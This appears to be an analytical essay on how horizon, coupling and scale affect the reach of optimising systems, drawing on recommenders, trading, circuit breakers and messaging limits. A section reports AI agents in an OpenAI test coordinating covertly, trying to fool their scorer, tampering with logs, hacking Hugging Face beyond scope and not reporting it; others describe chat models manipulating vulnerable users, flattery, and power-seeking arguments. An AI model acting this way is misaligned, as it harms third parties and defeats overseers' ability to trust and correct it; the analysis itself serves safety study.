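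Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that uses a program to predict applicants' grades. The program sees each applicant's gender and school. In this imaginary population, race affects which school people attend, school affects how well they do at university, and gender affects nothing. The best predictor uses the school, so a change in an applicant's race can change the prediction, even though the program never sees race. Everitt and colleagues say that there is a response incentive on race, meaning that every optimal policy responds to it. There is none on gender, because it doesn't help predict grades. A trading program that reads only prices responds to a mine closure in the same indirect way.

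The predictor cannot change anybody's race and has no incentive to. A system has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive over something only if its decision can affect that thing and the effect in turn changes how well the system does. In the diagram, a chain of arrows has to run from the square, through the thing, to the diamond. They prove that without such a chain there is no control incentive, whatever numbers are assigned to the diagram. If there is a chain, some assignment of numbers produces an incentive.

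Usefulness alone is therefore not enough. A recommender would do better if its users had arrived with more predictable tastes, but today's recommendation cannot affect the tastes they already had.

An influence incentive exists when every best policy changes something compared with doing nothing. This condition is weaker than a control incentive in one respect, because the system need not gain from the change. For example, if every fast route for a delivery driver wakes the same street at 5 a.m., the best policy always changes how the residents sleep. But the driver gains nothing by waking them and so has no control incentive over their sleep. Carroll and colleagues' theorem about long horizons covers cases where the system gains from the change itself, which are the cases that worry people most.

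### A recommender and a trading program

Suppose a recommender has to show a user either a political post or an apolitical one. In the diagram, the choice is a square, the user's clicks are a diamond, and the user's opinions after reading are a circle. Arrows run from the choice to the clicks, from the choice to the opinions, and from the opinions to the clicks.

Suppose the apolitical post has a 12 per cent chance of a click and doesn't change the user's opinions. The political post has a 10 per cent chance, but it stirs the user up, which raises the chance of a click on the next item from 20 to 35 per cent. The expected number of clicks over both items is 0.45 for the political post and 0.32 for the apolitical one, so a system that counts both shows the political post.

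We can test for a control incentive by keeping the political post on the screen but giving the user the opinions they would have had after the apolitical one. The expected clicks fall from 0.45 to 0.30. Part of the system's success therefore comes from its effect on the user's opinions, so it has a control incentive over them.

A system that counts only the first item shows the apolitical post, and swapping the opinions makes no difference to its score. Shortening the objective removes the arrow from opinions to clicks, which is roughly how MONA removes incentives to set up later rewards. This supports the view that a short horizon confines a goal. But if the political post had a 15 per cent chance of a click, the one-item system would show it and stir the user up anyway.

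A trading program with a small order has a simpler diagram. News affects the price, the price affects the program's decision, and the price a moment later affects its profit. No arrow runs from the order to the price, because the order is too small to move it. The program responds to events all over the world and has no incentive to control any of them.

A larger order adds the missing arrow and may create a control incentive over the price. That incentive need not cause trouble. A fund that wants to buy a million shares gains by keeping the price still, so it has a reason to buy gradually. Navinder Sarao's sell orders, by contrast, worked only if other traders reacted and the price fell.

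The hardest case for the third view is Waddell & Reed's program, which sold futures in proportion to trading volume and took no account of price. Because price was not part of its objective, the program had no control incentive over it, yet it was the largest seller on the day of the flash crash. The diagram can rule out a control incentive, but a system without one can do as much damage as a system that has one.

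Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that diagrams like these have other limits. They show which chains of influence exist but not how strong each one is, so a slight incentive looks the same as an overwhelming one. The person drawing the diagram also has to know what causes what, which is difficult for a platform with a billion users.

Even so, the method suggests a remedy. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user's original preferences predicts, instead of the clicks it actually gets. The recommender then gets no extra reward for changing the user's opinions. The model has to predict whether the user would click each post if they saw it alone, because otherwise the prediction would include the effects of earlier posts.

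### One-step learners that change their own future

These diagrams describe the best policy for an objective, but a trained system may not find that policy. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learner discovers that it can improve its results by changing its own future inputs. A click predictor, for example, can become more accurate by getting better at predicting its users or by driving away the ones who are hard to predict. A learner trained only on its immediate results might never discover the second method, even though the incentive is there.

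They tested this with a game in which a learner plays each round against its own previous move. These are the rewards:

| | It defected last round | It cooperated last round |
|---|---|---|
| It defects now | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| It cooperates now | −1 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always defects earns −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the learner should defect. If it cooperates, it has learned to give up reward now to improve its own future circumstances.

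Ordinary one-step learners almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward, but in large populations the learners often cooperated. When learners were compared, those that had been cooperating were earning 0 and those that had been defecting were earning −0.5, so population-based training copied the cooperators.

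A test with no rewards had a similar result. The learner had to predict two random numbers with an average of zero, so its best guess for each was zero. If it guessed above 0.5 for one of them, the other would stop varying in the next round. That guess added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error immediately but reduced the error later. Ordinary training did not lead learners to make this trade, but population-based training often did.

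Cooperation also arose without selection between learners. The researchers ran five trials of the game with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. They used no population and gave no weight to later rewards, but in three of the trials the learner cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. While it mostly cooperates, its cooperative moves usually follow other cooperative moves and earn 0. When it switches to defecting, its defections soon follow other defections and earn −0.5. Defecting comes to look worse because the learner compares its actions in circumstances it created.

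Krueger and colleagues partly fixed this by moving the learners between separate copies of the game, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited the next learner to arrive. Cooperation fell almost to the level of ordinary training, except in small populations with very frequent copying, where it reached as much as 20 per cent.

The remedy did not work well in their simulated news recommender, where showing users an article increased their interest in that topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually had only one type of user. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time, so a test on a less accurate recommender could have missed it.

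The researchers built these effects on users into the simulation, so it is evidence about training but not about real audiences. It weakens the case for relying on a short horizon, because the learners had a one-step horizon but were selected on longer-run results. A company does something similar when it tries twenty versions of a ranking for a month and keeps the few with the most returning users, even if each version optimizes only for the next click.

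### Simulated users whose opinions can change

Krueger and colleagues mostly studied learners that were supposed to be short-sighted. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied a recommender designed to plan ahead. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earned a point for each click.

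There were five users. The "strong left" user, for instance, started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking either of the other kinds. Whenever the recommender showed partisan users a post from the opposing side, they became more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research suggesting that seeing a lot of opposing content can make people more partisan.

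The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, although few of them got clicks. In the second half it showed posts from the user's own side, which the user was by then more likely to click. It did this to both left-wing and right-wing users, including some who were absent from its training. The centrist's preferences could not be shifted this way, and the recommender showed that user centrist posts.

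This depends on the horizon. Suppose, with invented figures, that eight opposing posts raise the strong-left user's click rate on left-wing posts from 40 per cent to the 75 per cent limit, and that fewer have no effect. The eight posts get 0.8 clicks, where left-wing posts would have got 3.2. If every later post is left-wing, the recommender gets 17.3 clicks over 30 posts instead of 12. Over 14 posts it gets 5.3 instead of 5.6, so a recommender with a horizon that short would not show the opposing posts.

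In the real simulation, the advantage of polarising users was smaller. A crude rule that recommended at random for ten posts, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned about as many clicks. The random posts may have polarised some users by chance, but the rule was not designed to do so. Although polarising users brought little or perhaps no meaningful gain in clicks, the recommender settled on that strategy each time the researchers retrained it.

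Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that Everitt and colleagues' remedy would be easy to apply. A user may become interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the platform, and a recommender tied to a model of that user's old preferences would keep showing them too little political content. To avoid this, the designers would have to separate changes the recommender caused from changes that would have happened anyway. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead suggest a mixed system in which the parts that serve other people, such as content creators, can plan ahead. Only the part that predicts the user's engagement, which could do better on its objective by changing the user, would have a short horizon.

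The simulated users responded to opposing posts in a fixed way. In trials on real feeds, political attitudes have mostly changed very little, so a real recommender may have much less to gain from a strategy of shifting them.

Language models can talk to people directly, which gives them more ways to change someone's mind. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chat models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. The users were simulated here too, but nobody had told the models that some were easier to manipulate than others.

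### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents with a limited task caused serious harm beyond that task. OpenAI was testing how well its agents, programs that carry out computer tasks without step-by-step instructions, could find and exploit security flaws. It had relaxed some of their safeguards to see what they could do, and it meant to keep each agent in a sealed environment, unable to contact the others. An automated scorer checked their answers.

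Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that around 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that agents also got into a group of computers inside OpenAI and exposed some of the company's internal data on the public internet.

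OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate for a total of six days at the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

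The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, written before the investigation, says that the agents broke in to steal the solutions. Later accounts put more weight on the scorer. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some of the problems were impossible and that the attack became part of the agents' research into how to trick the scorer. Shivam likewise reports that the agents originally aimed to get around the scorer, not to attack Hugging Face.

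The agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their task, and most continued anyway, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). One acknowledged in writing that the attack was out of scope, then justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it". Only a handful considered telling OpenAI about the unauthorised coordination, and none did.

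These findings are less certain than they sound. The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three, called its analysis "very credulous", because the agents' reasoning often swayed it. OpenAI also set the terms of the inquiry and limited its scope.

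If the account of motive is right, a diagram of the agents' task explains much of what happened. A chain of arrows runs from an agent's actions, through the scorer, to a pass, so the agent has a control incentive over the scorer. When a problem has no honest solution, the agent can pass only by cheating. Hugging Face was outside the test, but it became part of the chain once the agents treated breaking into it as a way to learn about the scorer. The objective ended with the test, but that deadline did not determine which computers the agents might find useful before then.

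This is evidence against the idea that a bounded task keeps a capable system's actions within bounds. It is weaker evidence about very short horizons, because the agents had days to plan. A method such as MONA might have discouraged this kind of work, but nobody has tested it on anything similar.

The episode also fits the view that coupling and scale matter. The message board let each agent use what the others had found, and work could pass down long chains. One agent issued hundreds of assignments, and investigators who sampled 30 agents' records found that nine of those agents had received work that traced back to it. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to say how much less damage 1,200 isolated agents would have done.

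The diagram does not explain why some agents accepted failure on their own task to help the rest, and wrote about this as a sacrifice for the swarm. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do that. Perhaps training had rewarded cooperation, or perhaps the agents were imitating the way people write about loyalty. Either way, anyone who inferred the agents' incentives from OpenAI's test alone would have missed part of what they were pursuing.

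METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and employed two of the investigators, had already documented 44 similar but smaller incidents in which agents from several companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping test environments and faking results. A collection of incidents cannot show how often agents behave this way, because it leaves out the tasks that went as planned.

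### From useful means to seeking power

Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". A sceptic might answer that the agents were trying to pass a test, not take over anything. The disagreement is partly about how far an agent will go to get something useful.

The philosopher David Thorstad, who wrote before the attack, thinks that the usual arguments about this prove less than their supporters claim. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) takes as his main target Joe Carlsmith's argument that some badly aligned AI systems will seek power over people, and that this will end with humanity losing control permanently. Arguments like this draw on instrumental convergence, in which Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

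- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would probably pursue power.
- They would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded.

Thorstad says the argument depends on the last claim, but its supporters mostly defend the first. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

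He also criticises mathematical attempts to close the gap. The best known, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, shows roughly that states with more options are better for most possible goals. Imagine an agent that can either switch itself off or enter a room where it can settle in any of three states, and suppose its goal depends only on where it ends up. If we assign its values to the four states in every possible order, being switched off comes out best in only a quarter of the orderings, so in that sense staying on is better for most goals.

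Thorstad responds by replacing the single "off" state with a place he calls Dreamland, which the agent can never leave but where it can move between many harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. If Dreamland has 20 states, it contains the best one in 20 of every 23 shuffles, or 87 per cent. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland. If they would, people have an easy way to make AI safe. If they would not, because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do, including when they face shutdown.

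Thorstad also objects more generally that real agents don't get their values by shuffling. It isn't luck that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and developers choose how to train their systems. An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), adds that many of these arguments involve an agent intelligent enough to overpower humanity but unable to understand why it shouldn't. As evidence that current models do understand, he reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

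One reply to Thorstad is that Carlsmith's premise requires only that some misaligned systems will seek power in harmful ways, which could be true even if most never did. The number of copies matters because behaviour that appears in one agent in a thousand will appear about once in a group the size of the one in July. Thorstad could fairly answer that even the claim about "some" systems needs an argument, and that a single power-seeking agent falls far short of a catastrophe.

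The July attack is a reason to give the evidence from GPT-4o less weight. A model's answer to a question about an obviously terrible plan may not predict what it does several days into a task it cannot complete. Many of the agents in July could state the relevant limit correctly but went past it. Understanding why something is wrong is therefore weaker protection than Thorstad's example suggests, at least in the models OpenAI was testing.

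But the same records also give him some support. One agent stopped short of deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's systems, citing "huge ethical risks", although it kept using access that it should not have had. Nothing the investigators reported comes close to an attempt to disempower humanity. The attack is good evidence that agents will sometimes pursue useful means that they recognise as off limits, but much weaker evidence about how far they would go, since these agents needed only a way past a scorer.

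## What happened when horizon, coupling or scale was changed

If an objective's horizon alone determined its footprint, changing the horizon should matter most, and cutting the links between markets or users should matter little. Exchanges, regulators and platforms have changed horizon, coupling and scale many times since 2010, mostly for their own reasons. Few kept a proper comparison group, and some changed two things at once, so the quality of the evidence varies widely.

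### From clicks to minutes to months

Until 2012 YouTube mainly recommended videos that people were likely to click. A click takes a second, so a misleading title was often enough to get one. In March 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that kept people watching. Cristos Goodrow, one of its engineering executives, later wrote in a blog post that views immediately fell by 20 per cent. YouTube kept the change, and by late 2016 people were watching a billion hours a day.

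YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time lengthened the horizon from seconds to minutes, but it also changed what YouTube measured. A click counts once whether the video lasts thirty seconds or an hour, whereas watch time gives creators a reason to make longer videos. YouTube published nothing that separates the two effects.

A later Google recommender lengthened the horizon more deliberately. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Minmin Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes how it gives each recommendation credit for what the user watches afterwards, as well as for the video itself. It learns from records of what earlier versions showed, so it has to correct for how often they showed each video. If the new version would show a video 2 per cent of the time and the old one showed it 1 per cent of the time, that record counts double.

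*The New York Times* reported in June 2019 that Chen had called this YouTube's most successful launch in two years, with a rise of nearly 1 per cent in views across the site. She also said it could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of recommending familiar content. Her remark is not a measurement of how users changed. The learning method changed along with the horizon, so the extra views cannot be credited to either one alone.

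Google's advertising experiments isolate the effect of time much better. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) examines whether poor ads teach people to ignore ads in general. Showing one group more ads for three months and counting the clicks would not answer this, because extra ads change the number of clicks from the first day, and that immediate effect varies with the season and is often much larger than the slow change in habits.

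The team solved this by comparing people who were seeing the same version. One group saw the new version every day. Each day, the team also drew a fresh group from people who normally saw the old version and showed them the new one for that day only. Any difference in clicks between the two groups therefore came from what they had seen on earlier days. After the trial, the team could also show everyone the same ads and check whether a difference remained.

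The team followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. In an invented example, extra ads raise revenue by 5 per cent at once but eventually make people 8 per cent less willing to click, with half of the remaining change happening each month. A one-week test would show a gain of nearly 4 per cent, but after three months revenue would be more than 2 per cent below its original level.

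Google acted on such results by roughly halving the number of ads on its mobile pages over about two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business. Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov found a similar pattern at Pandora, an internet radio service, where almost 35 million listeners heard different numbers of ads for 21 months. Ads drove listeners away three times as strongly as a one-month trial would have suggested.

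This is good evidence that horizon matters. When the companies measured results over months, they found a change in users' habits that short tests had missed, and Google showed people fewer ads as a result. But users' habits counted only because they affected the companies' own results. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that experiments on users cannot capture the effects on advertisers and publishers or their reactions, and a longer trial would not fix that.

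A longer horizon gave YouTube's system an incentive to change users' tastes, because new tastes could lead to more viewing. Google lost money when its pages changed users' habits, so a longer horizon gave the company a reason to avoid those changes.

Lengthening the horizon also raises the question of which judgements to count when a person's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that learns his preferences once and serves them for months may encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. A chatbot that maximises his approval at each moment may do better by changing his preferences. They compared eight ways of choosing which judgements count, and each either rewarded some unwanted influence or was so cautious that the best policy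 was often to do nothing.

Companies have started using measures that fall in between. YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos out of five stars and counts time spent on videos rated four or five as well spent. Lucas Maystre, Daniel Russo and Yu Zhao (2023) describe a Spotify podcast recommender that optimises listening over months, and they report substantial gains in randomised tests. Those gains are in people's use of Spotify, so they provide little evidence about any wider footprint.

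Financial markets have no equivalent test. In 2012 the European Parliament voted to require every order to stay in the order book for at least half a second, which would have lengthened the shortest horizons, but the final rules dropped the requirement.

### Pauses and price bands

The five-second pause in the 2010 crash applied to a single futures contract. In June 2010 American regulators approved a similar safeguard for individual shares. If a share's price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it stopped on every American exchange for five minutes, although traders could still enter and cancel orders. A pause like this reduces coupling, because a falling share cannot pull others down through new trades during the pause, but it doesn't change any program's objective horizon.

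According to Moise (2023), these circuit breakers stopped trading in large companies' shares too often, sometimes because of a mistaken trade, and the auctions that restarted it worked poorly. In 2013 the exchanges began to replace them with price bands, under a plan called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). For most large companies' shares, the band is 5 per cent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $25, nobody can trade below $23.75 or above $26.25. When the lowest offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the highest offer to buy reaches the top, traders have 15 seconds to accept or cancel it. If they do neither, trading stops for five minutes.

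Prices reached this state 97,195 times in 2025, and only about 11 per cent of these cases led to pauses, according to the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). In the rest, traders resolved the problem within 15 seconds. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator run the committee, so they are assessing their own system, but the counts suggest that even a few seconds to respond before a pause can be useful.

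Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found that large price moves that quickly reversed were rarer under the price bands than before any such circuit breakers existed. Whether the bands worked better than the first circuit breakers depended on the method used. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, found fewer trading pauses in large companies' shares under the bands than under the first breakers, more in smaller companies' shares, and no overall fall in cancelled trades.

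These comparisons are all between different years, and markets may have differed in other ways. Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, tried to estimate what would have happened without a pause. They matched 195 pauses on Nasdaq with 1,755 price moves of more than 5 per cent in five minutes in the same shares during the 17 months before the rule.

During the pauses, traders placed orders against the direction of the price move, and the prices implied by these orders predicted later prices well. But for about 30 minutes after trading resumed, volatility was twice as high as after the earlier moves, and the gap between buy and sell offers was wider. Volatility was also higher in the half-hour before a pause. This fits the "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt hurry to trade first, making the halt more likely.

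The paused share also moved less closely with the rest of the market after trading resumed, so the loss of coupling lasted longer than the pause. One weakness of the comparison is that many of these pauses required a 10 per cent move, while the earlier moves needed to reach only 5 per cent, so the paused shares may have been in more trouble to begin with.

In *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, Brugler, Linton and colleagues (2018) tested whether halting trading in one share protects others, using 600 London shares in July and August 2011. They compared halts with similar times when a share came within 1 per cent of the limit that triggers a halt but kept trading. A halt reduced volatility in the other shares by about half a standard deviation. The horizons of the programs trading those shares had not changed, so this is direct evidence that cutting links can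 have a substantial effect.

*Intraday Rallies and Crashes* suggests the opposite. It traced how halts under the first American circuit breakers affected other shares through arbitrage, and found large price movements and heavy trading in shares that were still open. Brugler and colleagues note that this study covered only 54 halts and that American breakers work differently. They also warn that their own result might not hold when the whole market is under stress.

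### The morning of 24 August 2015

American shares opened sharply lower on 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in China. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened down 5.2 per cent, was down 7.8 per cent by 9:35 and had risen back above its opening price by 9:40, according to the SEC staff note *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the note's summary.

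Trading halted 1,278 times on August 24, and 1,058 of those halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that people can buy and sell like shares, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. About 80 per cent of exchange-traded products did not halt.

Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. By 9:35 that morning, only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange had started trading, so traders could not be sure what many funds were worth. Trading halts then prevented them from buying funds that looked cheap.

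Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), in *US Equity Market Structure*, counted 773 trading halts when prices were rising and 505 when they were falling. They worked for BlackRock, which issues many exchange-traded funds (ETFs) and had an interest in blaming the rules. But the count suggests that the circuit breakers interrupted many recoveries. SEC staff also found that narrow price limits on the exchange NYSE Arca slowed the funds' rebound after halts, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca rules partly responsible for August ETF rout, SEC says*.

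Suppose a fund worth $100 has fallen to $70, and each restart can raise its price by at most 5 per cent. It needs eight restarts to recover, which means at least 40 minutes of pauses. On the day, one fund paused 11 times.

Three funds that track the S&P 500 allow a rough comparison. According to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), SPY and a Vanguard fund stayed fairly close to the futures price, with spreads about six times normal. Trading in an iShares fund halted twice, and between the halts its spread exceeded 250 times normal. The first halt may have driven arbitrageurs away, or trading may have halted because they had already left.

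Another breaker, which stops the whole market when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, did not trigger because the official index fell only 5.2 per cent. The index's publisher used Friday's closing prices for New York shares that had not yet opened there, which understated the fall.

The exchanges later changed how they set the day's first reference price for a security that does not trade in the opening auction. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that pauses fell by more than 75 per cent, so a poor starting price had probably caused many of the earlier pauses.

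In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading across its whole share market for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 per cent. The index reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the rule within a week of introducing it. Kim, Suardi and Zhao conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise prices, made the market slower to find the right ones and added to volatility.

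Market-wide circuit breakers halted trading in America on four days in March 2020. Global Trading reports that research by the World Federation of Exchanges found no sign of a magnet effect before market-wide halts, but that firms were more reluctant to offer to trade after them than after halts in single shares.

### Speed bumps and batch auctions

Speed bumps reduce coupling by much less. IEX, an American exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through 61 kilometres of coiled optical fibre. During the delay, it can update orders that track the national best price, so a faster trader cannot profit from outdated prices on those orders.

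In September 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a different version, which delayed most orders by 1 to 3 milliseconds but let some new offers from market makers skip the delay. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues found that market makers on Alpha benefited while trading elsewhere in Canada became more expensive. A Bank of Canada working paper by Lisa Anderson and colleagues found no effect on market-wide trading costs. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so the effect of the delay alone is hard to determine.

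Budish and colleagues propose a larger change, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at one price. In the example of the stale offer in Carteret, the rival firm hears the news from Chicago 2.15 milliseconds before the market maker. In a batch market, this head start is useful only if an auction happens between the two arrivals. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, this happens about 2 per cent of the time. Otherwise the market maker has time to withdraw its offer, and if it doesn't, rivals have to compete for the offer on price.

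No major stock exchange appears to have replaced continuous trading with auctions to end the speed race. Taiwan's exchange, which had run auctions every few seconds for years, moved to continuous trading in March 2020. Some European venues hold very short auctions alongside continuous markets, where fast traders can still use their advantage, so these venues don't test the proposal.

### Fewer links between people

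In 2018, after false rumours on WhatsApp contributed to mob killings in India, the company limited people there to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. It extended the limit worldwide in January 2019. In April 2020 it lowered the limit to one chat at a time for messages that had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards. WhatsApp said the number of such messages fell by 70 per cent within weeks.

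Whether a forwarding limit stops a message depends on the size of the limit and the share of readers who forward the message. Suppose the average chat has ten readers and 1 per cent of readers forward a message. If each of them forwards it to 20 chats, every reader brings in two more on average, and the message spreads until it runs out of people. With a limit of five chats, every reader brings in only half a new reader on average, and the message fades. But if a more appealing message is forwarded by 3 per cent of readers, each reader brings in 1.5 new ones under the five-chat limit, and the message keeps spreading. Only the one-chat limit, which reduces that number to 0.3, stops it.

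Philipe Melo and colleagues (2019) combined data from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia with a simulation, and found that forwarding limits slowed the spread of messages considerably but did not stop highly viral ones.

The 70 per cent figure comes from WhatsApp's own before-and-after comparison in the first weeks of the pandemic, and it covers only the messages that the rule targeted. People could copy a text into a new message, which would not count as forwarding. Because WhatsApp encrypts messages, outsiders can't check how often this happened.

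The 2020 US election trial on reshared posts had a much stronger design. In *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News But Do Not Detectably Affect Beliefs or Opinions*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting Facebook users to feeds with no reshared posts for three months. R Street, an American think tank, reports that reshares make up an estimated 25 per cent of the posts people see on Facebook, and that the study invited more than 14 million people and had 7,730 full respondents.

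Cutting the links that reshares create greatly reduced the political news participants saw, including news from untrustworthy sources. These participants also clicked and reacted less and knew less about the news, but their beliefs and opinions did not detectably change.

The Facebook trial had a comparison group, but like the other feed trials it changed only its participants' feeds, so the network stayed almost the same. WhatsApp's change applied to the whole network, with no comparison group.

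### Limits on size and speed

In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that makes brokers check orders automatically before they reach an exchange and block those that exceed limits on size or credit. On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes because its limits were inadequate. Its staff had installed new software on seven of eight servers. While handling 212 customer orders, the eighth sent out millions of its own. Each order took a fraction of a second, and the damage came from repeating them. A working cap on the firm's total position would have stopped the program much sooner.

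In 2022, Citigroup's limits were too loose to stop all of a mistaken order. Its controls blocked $255 billion of the order, more than half, but the trader dismissed a pop-up window containing 711 warnings and the rest went ahead.

Futures exchanges also cap the number of contracts one trader may hold. These caps do not limit selling speed, which was the main problem with Waddell & Reed's order in 2010.

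Charging for messages limits their rate more directly. In April 2012 Canadian regulators began charging firms according to how many messages they sent to exchanges. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that the number of orders, trades and cancellations fell by 30 per cent, but spreads widened by 9 per cent because the programs that sent the most messages cut back on market making. With fewer messages, prices on one exchange also react more slowly to prices on another, so the fees changed both scale and coupling.

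Platforms limit scale by giving a new ranking to a small share of users first. If a platform with a billion users starts with 1 per cent, a mistake reaches ten million people. Comparing these users with an equally large group can reveal a difference of about a thousandth of a standard deviation in anything the platform records for everyone.

Platforms also need to measure the combined effect of many small changes. Collis explains in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* that Facebook does this over a longer period by keeping a holdout group that sees none of the changes under test. One such group, about 0.5 per cent of users, had seen no ads for years. Collis and his co-authors asked more than 53,000 people to put a price on giving up Facebook, and found no significant difference in the prices given by those who saw ads and those who didn't.

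A small trial can still fail to reveal a harm that nobody is measuring. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, after a small trial in which users seemed to like it. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI had not tested specifically for flattery before the release, and it withdrew the update within days.

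Across these cases, cutting links often changed a great deal while horizons stayed the same, though not always for the better.

| Change | Factor | What moved | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube counts watch time instead of clicks | Horizon and the quantity counted | Views fell 20% at once | Weak, because the two changed together |
| YouTube credits later viewing | Horizon and learning method | Views rose nearly 1% | Moderate for views, none for effects on users |
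| Google and Pandora run long ad trials | Horizon of measurement | Ads cost more user attention than short tests showed | Strong for users, none for other people |
| Pauses and price bands for American shares | Coupling | Fewer large reversals, but volatility doubled for 30 minutes after a pause | Moderate, from comparisons between years |
| Halts in London shares, 2011 | Coupling | Volatility in other shares fell by half a standard deviation | Moderate, but an American study disagrees |
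| Halts on 24 August 2015 | Coupling | Arbitrage suffered and funds recovered slowly | Good on what happened, weak on how much the halts caused |
| China's market-wide halts, 2016 | Coupling | The market closed early on two days | Weak, from two days |
| TSX Alpha's speed bump | Coupling and fees | Researchers disagree about trading costs | Weak, because the two changed together |
| Batch auctions to end the speed race | Coupling | Unknown | Untested on a major exchange |
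| WhatsApp's forwarding limits | Coupling | Highly forwarded messages fell 70% | Weak, from the company's own figure |
| Facebook feeds without reshares | Coupling, for one reader at a time | Political news, clicks and news knowledge fell, but opinions did not detectably change | Strong for readers, none for the network |
| Canadian message fees | Scale and coupling | Messages fell 30% and spreads widened 9% | Moderate, but the two changed together |
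| Limits on order size | Scale | Citigroup's controls blocked over half of a mistaken order | Weak, from single cases |
| Staged release of ranking changes | Scale | Mistakes reach fewer people | Mostly arithmetic, with no published comparison |
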